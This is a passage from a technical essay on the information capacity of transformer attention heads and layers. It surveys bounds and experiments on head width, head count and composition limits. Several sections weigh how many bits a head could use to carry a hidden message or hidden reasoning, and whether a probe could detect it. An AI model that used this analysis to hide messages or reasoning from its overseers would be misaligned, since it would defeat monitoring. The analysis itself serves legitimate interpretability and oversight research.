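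The rate depends heavily on the model that reads the vector, so 1.2 bits per coordinate is not a constant. Both Llama-3.2-1B and Pythia-1.4B take vectors of 2,048 coordinates, but on books the gain was 2,120 bits for Llama-3.2-1B (about 1.0 per coordinate) and 793 bits for Pythia-1.4B (about 0.4). The lowest rate in the study was about 0.3, for Pythia-2.8B.

At 1.2 bits per coordinate, a head's 128 coordinates would carry about 150 bits. At 0.3 they would carry fewer than 40. These figures are illustrations, and there are good reasons not to treat them as measurements of a head:

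- The vector entered the model below the first layer, so all 32 layers could work on it and read from it, at every later position. A head's output passes through 128 coordinates and reaches only the layers above.
- The search knew the text in advance and took thousands of steps to find a vector for it. A model has to compute a value vector in one pass. According to Kuratov and colleagues, earlier methods that train a model to do the compression typically manage no more than about ten tokens per vector without loss.
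- The vectors were fragile. Separate searches for the same text often ended in very different places, and on the line between any two of these vectors there were always points where the model made errors. The averaging in a head could easily damage a code like this.

The experiment suggests a rough lower limit for real heads, though Kuratov and colleagues do not derive it. Information about the vector could reach later positions only through the keys and values that the model computed at the vector's position. Llama-3.1-8B has 8 shared key/value heads in each of 32 layers, or 256 heads. If 4,866 bits got through, each head must have carried about 19 bits on average. That figure combines what a head carried to all the positions that read from the vector, and some of it may have travelled through the keys rather than the values. Some heads may have carried nothing and others far more than 19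 bits.

### What a hidden message needs

A hidden message can be much smaller than any of this.

| Message | Bits |
|---|---|
| A yes or a no | 1 |
| A four-digit PIN | 13.3 |
| One token from Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 | 17 |
| The order of 16 objects | 44.3 |
| A 128-bit encryption key | 128 |

Even the lowest estimate, 19 to 27 bits, is enough to identify a token. A head that copies one token's identity has an easier job than that estimate assumes, because only one of the 128,256 names is active at a time, so the names don't interfere with one another. A 128-bit encryption key would take the entire capacity of a head with a signal-to-noise ratio of 3. The same 128 bits could encode seven arbitrary tokens, or perhaps about 40 tokens of ordinary prose if the receiver could fill in the predictable parts as well as Llama-3.1-8B did with books, where the vector supplied only about 3 bits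 per token.

A head could carry a yes-or-no answer in a very faint signal. Suppose the answer shifts each of the 128 coordinates up or down by a fifth of the noise's standard deviation. No single coordinate would look unusual, but a receiver that combined all 128 in the right proportions would get the answer right about 99% of the time. A probe trained on the whole value vector could do the same, provided the investigator knew what question to train it on.

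A capacity limit could therefore rule out long messages through one head at one position, but it has no bearing on short ones.

### A published bound on what a layer can read

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, propose a formula for the capacity of an attention layer. If $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of different states that a layer can distinguish in what it reads, then

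$$\log_2 |\mathcal{S}| = O\!\left(n_{heads} \cdot \log_2 L \cdot \sqrt{d_{head}}\right)$$

where $L$ is the length of the context in tokens. They work this out for 96 heads of width 128 and a context of 128,000 tokens, and get 18,425 bits per layer. (The example is meant to suggest GPT-4o, but OpenAI has not published that model's design, and the head count and width are those of GPT-3.) That comes to 192 bits per head, which looks reassuringly close to the other estimates.

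The agreement is weak evidence because the notation $O(\cdot)$ leaves room for an unknown constant, which the worked example sets to 1. The factor $\log_2 L$ is the number of bits needed to identify which token a head reads, and $\sqrt{d_{head}}$ stands for the number of value directions that remain distinguishable after the head has averaged over tokens. Guo and colleagues state that the square root is a modelling assumption. Their data cannot test it because the four open models they use to study scaling all have heads of width 128.

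Multiplying the two factors is also questionable. The proof treats each distinguishable direction as if it could address its own position in the text, but all of a head's coordinates share one attention pattern at each destination. Adding the bits for the address to the bits for the content seems more natural. The formula also has no explicit term for noise or precision, and without one, a number of directions can't be converted into a number of bits.

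None of this affects the paper's main result, because Guo and colleagues conclude that total capacity does not limit models. In one of their tasks, a model must rearrange a list of up to 16 items by swapping neighbours. Tracking the order of 16 items takes 44.3 bits, far below 18,425. Yet when 12 models worked without tools, their accuracy fell below 50% on problems that needed somewhere between 19 and 31 steps. Shortening the context window of Llama-3.3-70B from 128,000 tokens to 8,000, which lowers the bound by about a quarter, made essentially no difference.

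Their explanation is that attention spreads out as the reasoning gets longer, so each step recovers the current state less reliably. They found that attention became more spread out with each step, but they estimate that this accounts for only about 11% of the growth in errors. They attribute the rest to falling attention on the tokens that matter, which they did not measure independently.

Whatever the cause, a model can fail to track 44 bits accurately over thirty steps even if a single head can carry them all at once. The same presumably applies to hidden reasoning that has to update a state many times, but not to a hidden message that a model moves only once.

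### Measurements in small models

No one appears to have published a measurement of how many bits pass through a single head in an ordinary trained language model. Some papers use similar language for something else. For example, *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes heads as information channels, but measures each word's information by how far that word shifts the model's answers to a set of questions.

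Murphy's work on a small vision transformer comes closest to a direct measurement. The model classifies images and uses attention to pass information between square patches instead of tokens. Murphy added a bottleneck to each of its 36 heads, which replaces the head's output with a random draw from a Gaussian whose mean and spread depend on that output. The randomness makes the amount of information well defined. The Gaussian's divergence from a fixed standard Gaussian gives an upper limit on the information that gets through, and Murphy trained the model with a penalty on the total across heads.

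Without attention, the model classified 69.2% of images correctly, compared with 78.2% for the ordinary version. Allowing about 0.14 bits per patch, summed over all heads, raised accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points. Allowing about 1.4 bits per patch raised it by roughly 2 more points. Under the heaviest penalty only one head stayed active, and for 99% of patches it sent less than 0.72 bits. That head seemed to signal whether a patch was part of a repeated pattern. When Murphy pasted copies of a patch elsewhere in the image, the signal grew with the number of copies.

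So a fraction of a bit per patch can be useful. But these models were trained to send as little information as possible, and ordinary models aren't, so the results leave open how much a normal head carries.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, estimated the information in an attention layer's output without adding a bottleneck. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences from $K$ different random processes in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. In one regime, the model learned to recognise which process had produced a sequence. Its second attention layer averaged evidence from the whole sequence into a single vector. When the researchers replaced that vector with one from another sequence, the model's predictions followed the other sequence's process.

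During training, the estimated information in this vector about which process was at work grew towards $\log_2 K$ bits for $K$ processes, or 7 bits for 128. The task sets that ceiling, because identifying one of $K$ processes takes at most $\log_2 K$ bits. The estimate also assumes a simplified Gaussian model of how the vector varies.

Gibson and colleagues estimate that the model stops memorising when there are around 7,000 processes, which corresponds to about 13 bits in a residual stream of 64 coordinates. In a simplified version of the network, the number of processes it could handle grew roughly exponentially with the width of the vector, at least for narrow vectors, so the number of bits grew roughly in proportion to the width, as in Shannon's formula. But removing one hidden layer from the MLP that reads the vector cut the number of processes by a factor of ten, and the researchers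 locate the main bottleneck in that MLP rather than in the step that gathers the evidence.

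## Whether many narrow heads or a few wide ones carry more

A head has to attend to the right token before its OV path can copy anything useful. The queries and keys that select the token usually have the same number of dimensions as the value vector, so a head's width limits both which tokens it can pick out and how much it can copy from them. Designers can divide the same number of parameters into a few wide heads or many narrow ones, and researchers have found tasks on which each choice is far better than the other.

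In practice, most designers have followed one rule. Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna (2024), in *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers*, compared well-known transformers from 2017 onwards. The residual stream grew from 512 coordinates to as many as 16,384, but queries and keys stayed between 64 and 144 numbers long, and the number of heads was nearly always $d_{model}/d_{head}$. The original reason was only to give a layer as many parameters as one head of full width would have. (Some newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3, break the rule.)

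### How key width limits selection

In a text of $n$ tokens, a head's attention scores form an $n \times n$ table. Each entry is a dot product of two vectors with $d_{head}$ numbers, so the table has rank at most $d_{head}$. The softmax then subtracts one constant per row from the scores, if we look at the logarithms of the weights:

$$\log A_{ij} = s_{ij} - \log \sum_k e^{s_{ik}}$$

This raises the rank by at most 1, to no more than 129 for a head of width 128. An arbitrary pattern over thousands of tokens needs a much higher rank, so the head cannot produce most possible patterns.

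Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020) proved an early result of this kind in *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models*. If a head is at least as wide as the text is long, and the token vectors are linearly independent, its weights can be chosen to produce any given pattern of positive attention. A narrower head cannot produce some patterns, whatever its weights. They linked this to Google's BERT-Large, which has a residual stream of 1,024 coordinates and trained mostly on texts of 128 tokens. With 8 heads, each head is 128 wide, which matches the text length. Going from 8 heads to 32 with the same number of parameters lowered the model's score on a question-answering benchmark from 90.9 to 90.5.

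That loss is small, given that the heads are a quarter as wide. Bhojanapalli and colleagues proposed making every head as wide as the text is long, which is impractical for a context of 128,000 tokens and more than most heads need. A head can put nearly all of its attention on one token by giving that token's key the highest score by a large enough margin. With exact arithmetic, two coordinates are enough for this. If the keys are different points on a circle, a query pointing towards one of them gives it the highest score, and lengthening the query widens the margin. Amsel and colleagues cite a later proof that for a text of $n$ tokens, a width of order $\log n$ is enough for any sparse pattern, in which each token attends to only a few others.

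### How many pairings the keys and queries can store

In *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, Adler (2025) studied how many relations between tokens a layer can hold in its query and key matrices. The task has $m$ items, each with a fixed vector of $d_{model}$ numbers, and a list of $m'$ directed pairs, such as a country and its capital. Given any selection of the items, the layer has to find every listed pair within it. The simplest version has no softmax or OV path, and a pair counts as found if its score from at least one head exceeds a threshold. Adler measures the layer's size by its total key width, $D_K = h \times d_k$, for $h$ heads of width $d_k$.

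A counting argument gives the lower bound. Every possible list of pairs needs different weights, and the query and key matrices together contain $2\, d_{model} D_K$ numbers. If each number holds $b$ usable bits, then, leaving out the threshold,

$$2\, b\, d_{model} D_K \;\ge\; \log_2 \binom{m(m-1)}{m'} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad D_K = \Omega\!\left(\frac{m'}{d_{model}} \log \frac{m^2}{m'}\right)$$

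For example, a list of 10,000 pairs among 10,000 items takes about 147,000 bits to specify. With $d_{model} = 1{,}000$ and 2 usable bits per weight, the total key width must be at least 37. Like Wong's limits, this limit applies to storage in the weights, not to transmission between tokens.

The bound doesn't depend on the number of heads, but that number matters when we try to build a layer that comes close to the bound. Adler's construction begins with an easy case, where each item has its own coordinate. Each item gets a random signature, a string of $d_k$ numbers, each +1 or −1. An item's key is its own signature, and its query is its partner's signature. The right pair then scores $d_k$, while wrong pairs typically score around $\sqrt{d_k}$ in size, so at width 64 the scores are 64 and about 8. A single head whose width is proportional to $\log m$ can distinguish all the right pairs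 from the wrong ones.

The difficulty comes when there are more items than dimensions. The items' vectors then overlap, as features in superposition do, so each query contains traces of signatures that belong to other items' partners, and each key contains traces of other items' signatures. If a head stores the pairings of $B$ items, these traces add noise to its scores of roughly

$$\frac{B}{d_{model}} \sqrt{d_k \log m}$$

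The right pair still scores about $d_k$. To stay clear of the noise, $d_k$ has to grow in proportion to $(B/d_{model})^2 \log m$. If $h$ heads divide the items equally, each stores $m/h$ of them, and the total width becomes

$$D_K \;\propto\; h \left(\frac{m}{h\, d_{model}}\right)^2 \log m \;=\; \frac{1}{h}\left(\frac{m}{d_{model}}\right)^2 \log m$$

Doubling the number of heads halves the total width the layer needs, until there are $m/d_{model}$ heads. Beyond that, further splitting saves nothing, because each head still needs a width of order $\log m$ for its signatures. With eight times as many items as dimensions, eight heads together need about an eighth of the width a single head would.

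Separate heads help even if each item has exactly one partner to attend to, because the pairings in one head add no noise to the scores in another. But this works only if the layer keeps the heads' scores separate. If it added them together, several narrow heads would be mathematically identical to one wide head. Adler's simplest version keeps the scores separate by taking the highest one, and a real transformer does so by giving each head its own softmax.

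With a softmax, Adler's construction needs another factor of $\log m$ in total width, and the advantage of many heads shrinks to about $(m/d_{model})/\log m$. For Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary and width, that ratio is only about 3, ignoring unknown constants. Adler notes that the comparison applies only to this construction, so a different single-head design might do better.

### Experiments with many narrow heads

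Adler trained small layers on lists in which every item has one partner, with up to 512 items and 16 to 64 dimensions in the main set of runs. Accuracy rose sharply once the total key width passed a threshold, and the threshold closely followed the formula:

$$D_K^{*} \approx 1.19 \cdot \frac{m \log m}{d_{model}} \qquad (R^2 = 0.944)$$

The best number of heads grew roughly in proportion to $m/d_{model}$, as the theory predicts. At the threshold, these heads were 5 to 24 coordinates wide, with a median of 11. With a softmax added, the layers needed more width, but using several heads was still an advantage.

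Another experiment added a value channel. Each of 64 items carried a message, and the layer had to deliver the partner's message instead of only identifying the partner. With 16 dimensions, a single head's error stayed high however wide its keys were, while using four or more heads reduced it sharply. With 32 dimensions, a single head was competitive, and at low total widths it sometimes beat 16 very narrow ones, but four or eight heads reached the lowest error. The value matrix was random and frozen, so the layers could learn only where to read. The experiment is therefore good evidence that poor selection can ruin copying, but it does not show how the width of the OV path should be divided.

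Adler's most realistic test used a complete transformer block, including an MLP, and frozen token vectors from GPT-2 small. The block had to learn a fixed partner for each of 6,144 common tokens, eight times the number of dimensions. For example, if the partner of "cat" is "table" and the prompt pairs "table" with "seven", the block should answer "seven" when given "cat". Each pair in the prompt occupied one position, so the block never had to read from two places. With several heads and a total key width of 512, the block came close to perfect accuracy. With one head and a total width of 256 or more, accuracy fell to nearly zero in some runs and levelled off at about 81% in the rest.

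Those collapses can't come from a lack of capacity, because a head of width 256 can do anything a head of width 128 can by setting the extra coordinates to zero, and the narrower head did not collapse. At least part of the advantage of several heads must be that they are easier to train. Saratchandran, Teney and Lucey (2025), in *Leaner Transformers*, argue on similar grounds for more heads, which they say improve the numerical conditioning of the attention block. By adding heads and removing layers, they cut the number of parameters by up to 30–50% without losing accuracy on several image and language tasks.

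### A task that needs wide heads

*Quality over Quantity in Attention Layers* (Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna, 2025), the conference version of their work, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It studies nearest-neighbour search. The input is a set of random points on a sphere in $d$ dimensions, plus one more point, $y$. The layer has to return whichever of the other points is closest to $y$.

A single full-width head can easily find the point closest to $y$. On a unit sphere, the closest point has the largest dot product with $y$. So the head can use each point as its own key and $y$ as the query, multiply the scores by a large number so that the closest point gets nearly all the attention, and copy that point. This works for any number of points.

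Heads with narrow keys do extremely badly at it. For two random points at right angles to each other, and heads of key width $r$, Amsel and colleagues proved that the average squared error is at least $\epsilon$ whenever the number of heads $H$ satisfies, informally,

$$H \lesssim \left(\frac{d}{r}\right)^{1/\epsilon}$$

Halving the error therefore means roughly squaring the number of heads. (Returning the average of the two points gives an error of 0.5.) If the error has to be smaller than about $1/d$, the number of heads grows exponentially with $d$. The proof allows full-width value matrices and lets each head use any scoring rule that depends on only $r$ directions of the candidate points, so narrow keys alone are enough to cause the failure.

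The right answer depends on the sign of $(x_1 - x_2) \cdot y$, a sum over $d$ directions that all matter equally. A head with narrow keys, of width $r$, has access to only $r$ of them. A random head of width 1 picks the right point slightly more than half the time, with an edge of order $1/\sqrt{d}$. If 52% of the heads copy one point and 48% copy the other, the layer outputs roughly the average of the two instead of the right point.

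A later layer could count the votes. Amsel and colleagues constructed a two-layer network that does this for two candidates, using extra labels on the points. The number of heads it needs grows only as $d^3/\epsilon^2$. They conjecture that no transformer of fixed size with narrow heads can work for every number of candidates, however many layers it has.

Their experiments used 16 points in 64 dimensions, and the task was to find the farthest point instead of the nearest. A five-layer model with 128 heads of width 32 in each layer did no better than a one-layer model with a single head of width 64. They also repeated a well-known experiment in which a transformer learns linear regression from examples in its prompt. The original model had 8 heads, and fewer, wider heads gave better accuracy with the same number of parameters.

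### Why the two tasks favour different heads

| | Adler's pairings | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Items from a fixed list | New random points every time |
| What the weights have to store | A separate partner for each item | One rule for all points |
| What a key has to contain | A short label for the item | The point's position in every direction |
| Main cause of errors | Too many pairings in one head | Directions that the key leaves out |

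A short key works for Adler's task because identifying one of $m$ items takes only about $\log_2 m$ bits. Extra width helps only by reducing noise, and dividing the pairings among several heads does that more efficiently. Nearest-neighbour search has no pairings to divide. Two points may be nearly identical in the directions a head reads and very different in the rest, so a short key isn't enough.

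Language probably involves both kinds of selection. Finding an earlier copy of the same word, or a name that an earlier layer has marked as an aunt's, only requires matching a label. Finding the sentence closest in meaning to the current one may require many directions at once. Amsel and colleagues acknowledge that their proof depends on data with no preferred directions, while text consists of discrete tokens. In notes to the talk *Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers*, Amsel also says the work does not show that low rank is a bad idea in practice for most problems.

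The limited evidence from language models suggests that a moderate number of heads works best. BERT-Large did slightly worse with more than 8 heads, while Adler cites GPT-2 experiments in which merging heads at a fixed total width made ordinary softmax attention worse.

Hidden content is more worrying when the model can find it by a label. A head needs only a few key coordinates to find one marked token among thousands, so narrow keys are unlikely to prevent a model from retrieving a short message it stored earlier. They would be a more serious obstacle if the model had to find the message by comparing meanings in detail.

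### What extra width cannot replace

For some tasks, a single head cannot match several heads, however wide it is. *Two (narrow) Heads Are Better than (an Arbitrarily Wide) One* (Tesfaye, 2026) shows that two narrow heads can solve a problem about paths in a graph that one head cannot solve at any width. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye, 2026) extends this to any number of heads using parity, which is whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. A single attention layer with $k$ heads can compute the parity of $k$ bits but not of $k+1$, even with unlimited width and perfect precision.

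The proof is short. For each input $x$, the layer answers "even" or "odd" according to the sign of a sum with one fraction per head:

$$\Delta(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{s_j(x)}{d_j(x)}$$

Here $d_j(x) > 0$ is the denominator of head $j$'s softmax, and $s_j(x)$ is the head's weighted evidence for "even". Both are sums over tokens, and each term depends on at most one bit.

With one head and two bits, only the numerator affects the sign. It has the form $s(x_1, x_2) = a + b(x_1) + c(x_2)$, and therefore

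$$s(0,0) + s(1,1) = s(0,1) + s(1,0)$$

Parity would require both terms on the left to be zero or more and both terms on the right to be negative, but the two sides are equal, so this is impossible. With $k$ heads, multiplying $\Delta(x)$ by all the denominators gives a sum of products with $k$ factors each. Each product is unaffected by at least one of the $k+1$ bits. Flipping that bit changes the parity but not the product, so the total over even inputs again equals the total over odd inputs, which gives the same contradiction.

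Other functions are much harder than parity. Rajaraman and colleagues show that almost all yes-or-no functions of $n$ bits need on the order of $2^n/n^2$ heads. For 20 bits, that is about 2,600 heads, up to a constant factor.

These limits apply to attention without an MLP. With a large enough MLP, one head is enough to compute the parity of a string of fixed length. The head gives every bit equal attention and passes on the fraction of ones in a single value coordinate, and the MLP works out whether the number of ones was odd. More generally, Yu and Jiang (2026) prove in *The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation* that if the embedding dimension grows in proportion to the length of the text, a single head can gather the entire input and leave the rest of the computation to the MLP. So the parity result limits what heads can compute while they are moving information,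 not what a model can compute from that information afterward.

### How much of their width queries and keys use

Xie, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention via Feature Sparsity*, measured the queries and keys of Qwen3-0.6B, a small model whose heads are 128 wide, on a sample of scientific papers, computer code, legal texts and medical abstracts. Typically, about 50 to 60 of a head's 128 directions accounted for 90% of the spread, with slightly fewer for keys than for queries. This count is a simpler definition of effective rank than the entropy formula of Wang and colleagues, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

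Xie and colleagues also trained a version from scratch with queries and keys of width 64 instead of 128, and it was clearly worse, which suggests that half the width isn't spare. Its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, was 6.03, compared with 4.66 at full width. In another version, they kept all 128 coordinates but set all except the 16 largest in each query and key to zero. That model's perplexity was 4.81, almost as good as the original's.

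So a single token may need only a few coordinates, as long as the head has many available. Different tokens used different coordinates, and across the whole sample the model used its coordinates almost equally often. This fits Adler's account, in which the number of items a head must distinguish determines how much room it needs.

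## What one layer cannot gather from many tokens

An attention head returns a vector of the same size whether it attends to one token or 10,000, because only the weighted sum of the values reaches the destination. This matters a great deal when the answer depends on many tokens at once, but hardly at all when a single token contains it.

To see how much survives the averaging, pick a destination $i$ and divide the text it can read into blocks. For a block $F$, define a weighted sum and a normaliser:

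$$N_F = \sum_{j \in F} e^{s_{ij}}\, v_j, \qquad Z_F = \sum_{j \in F} e^{s_{ij}}$$

If three blocks $F$, $G$ and $X$ cover the text, the head's output is

$$\text{out}_i = W_O\, \frac{N_F + N_G + N_X}{Z_F + Z_G + Z_X}$$

So a block affects the output only through the $d_{head}$ numbers in $N_F$ and the single number $Z_F$, however many tokens it contains. A single token also affects the output through $d_{head} + 1$ numbers.

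For example, a head with one value coordinate might attend to a block of three tokens with values 4, 0 and 1 and unscaled weights $e^{s}$ of 1, 1 and 2. The weighted sum is 6 and the normaliser is 4. A block of two tokens with values 3 and 0 and weights of 2 each also gives 6 and 4, so swapping one block for the other doesn't change the head's output at the destination.

With $H$ heads and $p$ bits per number, everything a block can tell one destination in one layer fits into a message of

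$$H\,(d_{head} + 1)\,p \text{ bits.}$$

For Llama-3.1-8B at 16-bit precision, this comes to $32 \times 129 \times 16 = 66{,}048$ bits. (Sharing value matrices between heads doesn't shrink the message, because each of the 32 heads weights the tokens differently.) Even a perfect encoding could fit only about 3,900 arbitrary tokens into that many bits.

### Why one layer cannot compose two functions

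Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, used this count to prove that a single attention layer cannot reliably answer questions like "What is the profession of John's mother?" The prompt lists everyone's mother, then every mother's profession, and ends with the question. If $g$ is the first table and $f$ is the second, the answer is $f(g(\text{John}))$. Each table has $n$ entries, each with $n$ possible values.

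The proof replaces the layer with three people. Faye knows $f$, Grace knows $g$, and Xavier has to give the answer. All three know $x$. Faye and Grace can each send Xavier a message, but they can't talk to each other.

1. Grace can send as much as she likes, so she may as well send the answer to her half, "Helen".
2. Faye doesn't know that the question is about Helen. There are $n^n$ possible tables $f$, so she needs $n \log_2 n$ bits to describe hers completely.
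3. If she sends fewer bits, at least two different tables lead to the same message. With $n = 4$ there are 256 tables, but a 7-bit message has only 128 values.
4. Those two tables differ for at least one woman. If she is John's mother, Xavier receives the same messages in both cases and must be wrong in one of them.

Now suppose that an attention layer could always answer correctly. Faye could then compute $N_F$ and $Z_F$ for her part of the prompt, for every head, and send them to Xavier. Grace could do the same with hers. Xavier would add his own terms, divide, and apply whatever the model does after attention. Faye's message would be only $H(d+1)p$ bits long, so the layer must sometimes fail when

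$$H(d+1)p < n \log_2 n$$

A larger MLP after the attention wouldn't help, because the proof lets Xavier do any computation at all.

The theorem's "embedding dimension", $d$, is the length of a head's output, $d_{head}$, though the name suggests the width of the residual stream. The paper's definitions use $d$ for the former and a capital $D$ for the latter, and in the proof Faye sends $d$ numbers per head plus the normaliser. For Llama-3.1-8B, $d_{head}$ is 128, so the bound takes effect from about 5,300 entries per table. If $d$ were the residual stream's width, 4,096, the threshold would be about 124,000.

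Peng and colleagues also proved how often the layer must fail. If the message falls $R$ bits short, the probability of a wrong answer, averaged over all possible tables and questions, is at least

$$\frac{R}{3\,n \log_2 n}$$

For tables of 10,000 entries, $n \log_2 n$ is about 132,900 bits and the shortfall is about 66,800, so one Llama-sized layer would get at least 17% of the questions wrong. The formula never guarantees an error rate above one third. It also assumes random tables, and tables with regular patterns take fewer bits to describe. On the other hand, Faye can use the best possible code in the proof, while a weighted sum of value vectors is probably a very poor one, so a real layer might fail on much smaller tables.

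One profession out of 10,000 takes 13.3 bits, which a single head could probably carry. But the head's attention is set before the layer has identified Helen as John's mother, so the head would have to bring back enough of the table to cover every possible mother. Even a single lookup can have this problem. If a prompt lists birthplaces and ends with "where was Einstein born?", the last token doesn't contain the name "Einstein", so the same argument applies to an answer at that position.

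A second layer removes the difficulty, because the first layer can fetch "Helen" and the second can use "Helen" as its query to fetch her profession. Faye could simulate the first layer because the tokens in her block contained no information from other tokens yet, but by the second layer they do, so the proof no longer works.

### Picking out several tokens and finding triples

Composition is hard for one layer because the head lacks the information to identify which token to attend to. *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2023) studies a task where the input supplies that information. Each token comes with a list of $q$ positions, such as 4, 17 and 90. For each token, the layer has to return the average of the vectors stored at those positions.

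One head can do this if its width is at least the length of the stored vectors plus a constant times $q \log N$, where $N$ is the length of the text. It cannot do it accurately if its query has fewer than about $q$ bits, because the query is the head's only description of what to read. For example, if the list contains one position from each of $q$ pairs, there are $2^q$ possible lists, and each needs a different query. The head still uses memory efficiently, since a recurrent network, which reads the text in order and keeps a running state, needs a state of order $N$ bits for the same task.

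Sanford and colleagues then compared two matching problems on a list of whole numbers. The first is to determine, for each number, whether it and another number in the list add up to a multiple of $M$. A single head of width 3 can do this by placing the numbers around a circle so that the attention score is highest when two of them add up to a multiple of $M$.

The second problem asks for two other numbers that complete such a sum. This is far harder, because whether one token is useful depends on which others are present, and a head scores each token separately against the query. Sanford and colleagues proved that one layer fails on long enough lists unless

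$$m\,p\,H > \frac{c\,N}{\log \log N}$$

where $m$ is the width of a head and $c$ is an unspecified constant. The total size of the heads therefore has to grow almost in proportion to the text. (Because $c$ is unknown, the bound gives no threshold for a particular model.)

The problem becomes easy again when the input gives hints about where the matching numbers are. If the two other numbers are always next to each other, two layers are enough, since the first can add neighbours and the second can look for a match. If all three lie within a short window, one head can copy the window's contents into separate coordinates, and the MLP can compute the sums. Sanford and colleagues expect that language mostly offers such hints. For example, a model can link a subject, verb and object by first finding a pair and then finding the third. They conjecture, but did not prove, that without hints even a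 model with many layers cannot find triples efficiently.

### Allowing unlimited precision

The proofs above all count bits. If a model could compute with infinitely many digits, a single number could hold an entire table, and counting bits would prove no limit. *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues, 2025) closed this gap by counting patterns of answers instead.

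Their measure, the split-VC dimension, divides the input into a question and a table that we can fill in as we like. The dimension is at least $m$ if there are $m$ questions whose answers can be made to take all $2^m$ combinations of yes and no by changing the table. Looking up an entry in a table of length $n$ has a dimension of at least $n$, because each entry can be set independently.

An attention layer still receives the table as only $H(d+1)$ numbers, even if each has endless digits. It then puts them through a short formula, and a short formula with few adjustable numbers can produce only a limited range of answer patterns. It follows that

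$$\max\{d, H, L\} \ge \big(\text{split-VC}(f)\big)^{\Omega(1)}$$

where $L$ is the size of the MLP that reads the result. So a one-layer model must grow as some power of $n$ to compose functions or find triples, no matter how precise its arithmetic is.

For this result, Kozachinskiy and colleagues have to limit the size of the MLP, which Peng's proof does not, because a large enough network could unpack a table from the digits of one number. They also leave the power unspecified. *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity* (Hsu, 2026) makes the same trade-off explicit for a different task. If a rational function (a ratio of two polynomials) is applied to the heads' output, the number of heads times the degree of that function must grow in proportion to the length of the input, however wide the value vectors are.

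Precision still matters despite the split-VC result. For every number of bits $p$, Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman's *Every Bit Counts* (2026) constructs a test of whether two strings are equal that a one-layer transformer can pass with $p$ bits of fixed-point precision but not with $p - 1$.

### How little is proved about deeper models

Real language models have dozens of layers, and the theory has much less to offer there. Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu proved the first limit for several layers that doesn't rest on an unproved conjecture. In the form that appears in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), a model with $L$ layers cannot solve a composition task with $L$ sequential steps if

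$$H\,d\,p \le n^{2^{-4L}}$$

where $n$ is the length of the prompt. For a model with heads like Llama-3.1-8B's, $Hdp$ is 65,536, or $2^{16}$. With two layers the exponent is 1/256, so the theorem applies only to prompts of at least $2^{4096}$ tokens. The bound is an important step in the mathematics, but it has no bearing on any prompt that could exist.

This proof also counts bits. According to *Indexing* (2026), proving a similar limit for several layers with infinite precision remains an open problem.

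Peng and colleagues used a different argument for deeper models. A computer can calculate the output of any fixed number of layers using memory that grows only with the logarithm of the prompt's length. If a standard conjecture about memory is true, a computer with so little memory cannot solve reachability, the problem of whether a path of arrows leads from one point in a network to another. In that case, no fixed number of layers can solve it for prompts of every length. But the argument doesn't give the length at which a given model would start to fail.

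### A model of bandwidth in whole language models

Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) suspected that language models can pass much less information between positions than their size suggests. In *Lost in Transmission*, they built a simple, more abstract model of that limit, the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO).

It works rather like two people sharing a long document. One reads the first part and leaves a short note, without having seen the rest. The other has the remaining part and the note, and may look up a few words in the first part before answering. In the formal version:

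- The note is a summary of the prefix in at most $a$ bits. This is the prefix bandwidth.
- The lookups return at most $b$ tokens of the prefix. This is the attention bandwidth. The rule that selects them may depend on the whole suffix, but it has to judge each prefix token separately. If more than $b$ tokens qualify, an arbitrary $b$ of them arrive.
- Both readers can do unlimited computation, and the method must give the right answer for every input and every place where the text could be split.

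A problem is BAPO-easy if some fixed $a$ and $b$ are enough for inputs of any length, and BAPO-hard otherwise.

| Problem | Bandwidth that is enough | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Return the item at a given index | 1 token | Easy |
| Check whether two strings are equal | 1 bit and 1 token | Easy |
| Is the number of ones odd? | 1 bit | Easy |
| Are more than half of the bits ones? (majority) | about $\log_2 n$ bits | Hard |
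| Is there a path from $s$ to $t$? (reachability) | grows with the number of arrows | Hard |

Index lookup is easy because the suffix contains the index, so the selection rule can pick out exactly one token. Checking two strings for equality is nearly as simple. The rule selects any token that differs from its counterpart, and one such token proves the strings unequal.

For majority, the second reader needs to know how many ones the prefix contains. It learns almost nothing about the total by looking up a few individual bits, and a note with the count gets longer as the text does. Schnabel and colleagues proved that even a number of lookups almost proportional to $n$ shortens the required note by at most a constant factor.

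Reachability is harder still. An arrow in the prefix matters only if other arrows connect it to both ends of the path, so a rule that judges each arrow separately can't find the useful ones. The proof constructs many prefixes that contain the same decoy arrows, chosen so that the lookups always land on them. There are more prefixes than possible notes, so two prefixes must share a note. Some suffix gives those two prefixes opposite answers, yet the second reader sees the same thing in both cases.

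A problem is "hard" here if the note it needs grows with the length of the input, even if that note stays small. For 200 bits, majority needs a note of only 8 bits, well below the lowest estimates of what a single head can carry. A real head doesn't need such a note, because it can average the bits, as in the single-head method for parity. The oracle's lookups have no equivalent of this averaging, and nobody has proved a formal link between BAPOs and transformers. The value of the BAPO model therefore depends on whether it predicts what trained models do.

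### Whether language models fail where the theory predicts

Schnabel and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a smaller model from each family. They used 100 examples at each of four input sizes, about 6, 50, 100 and 200, and the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Most models did well on index lookup and equality at every size. On majority, reachability and a version of triple matching, accuracy fell as the inputs grew, and at 200 no model did better than the 50% expected from guessing.

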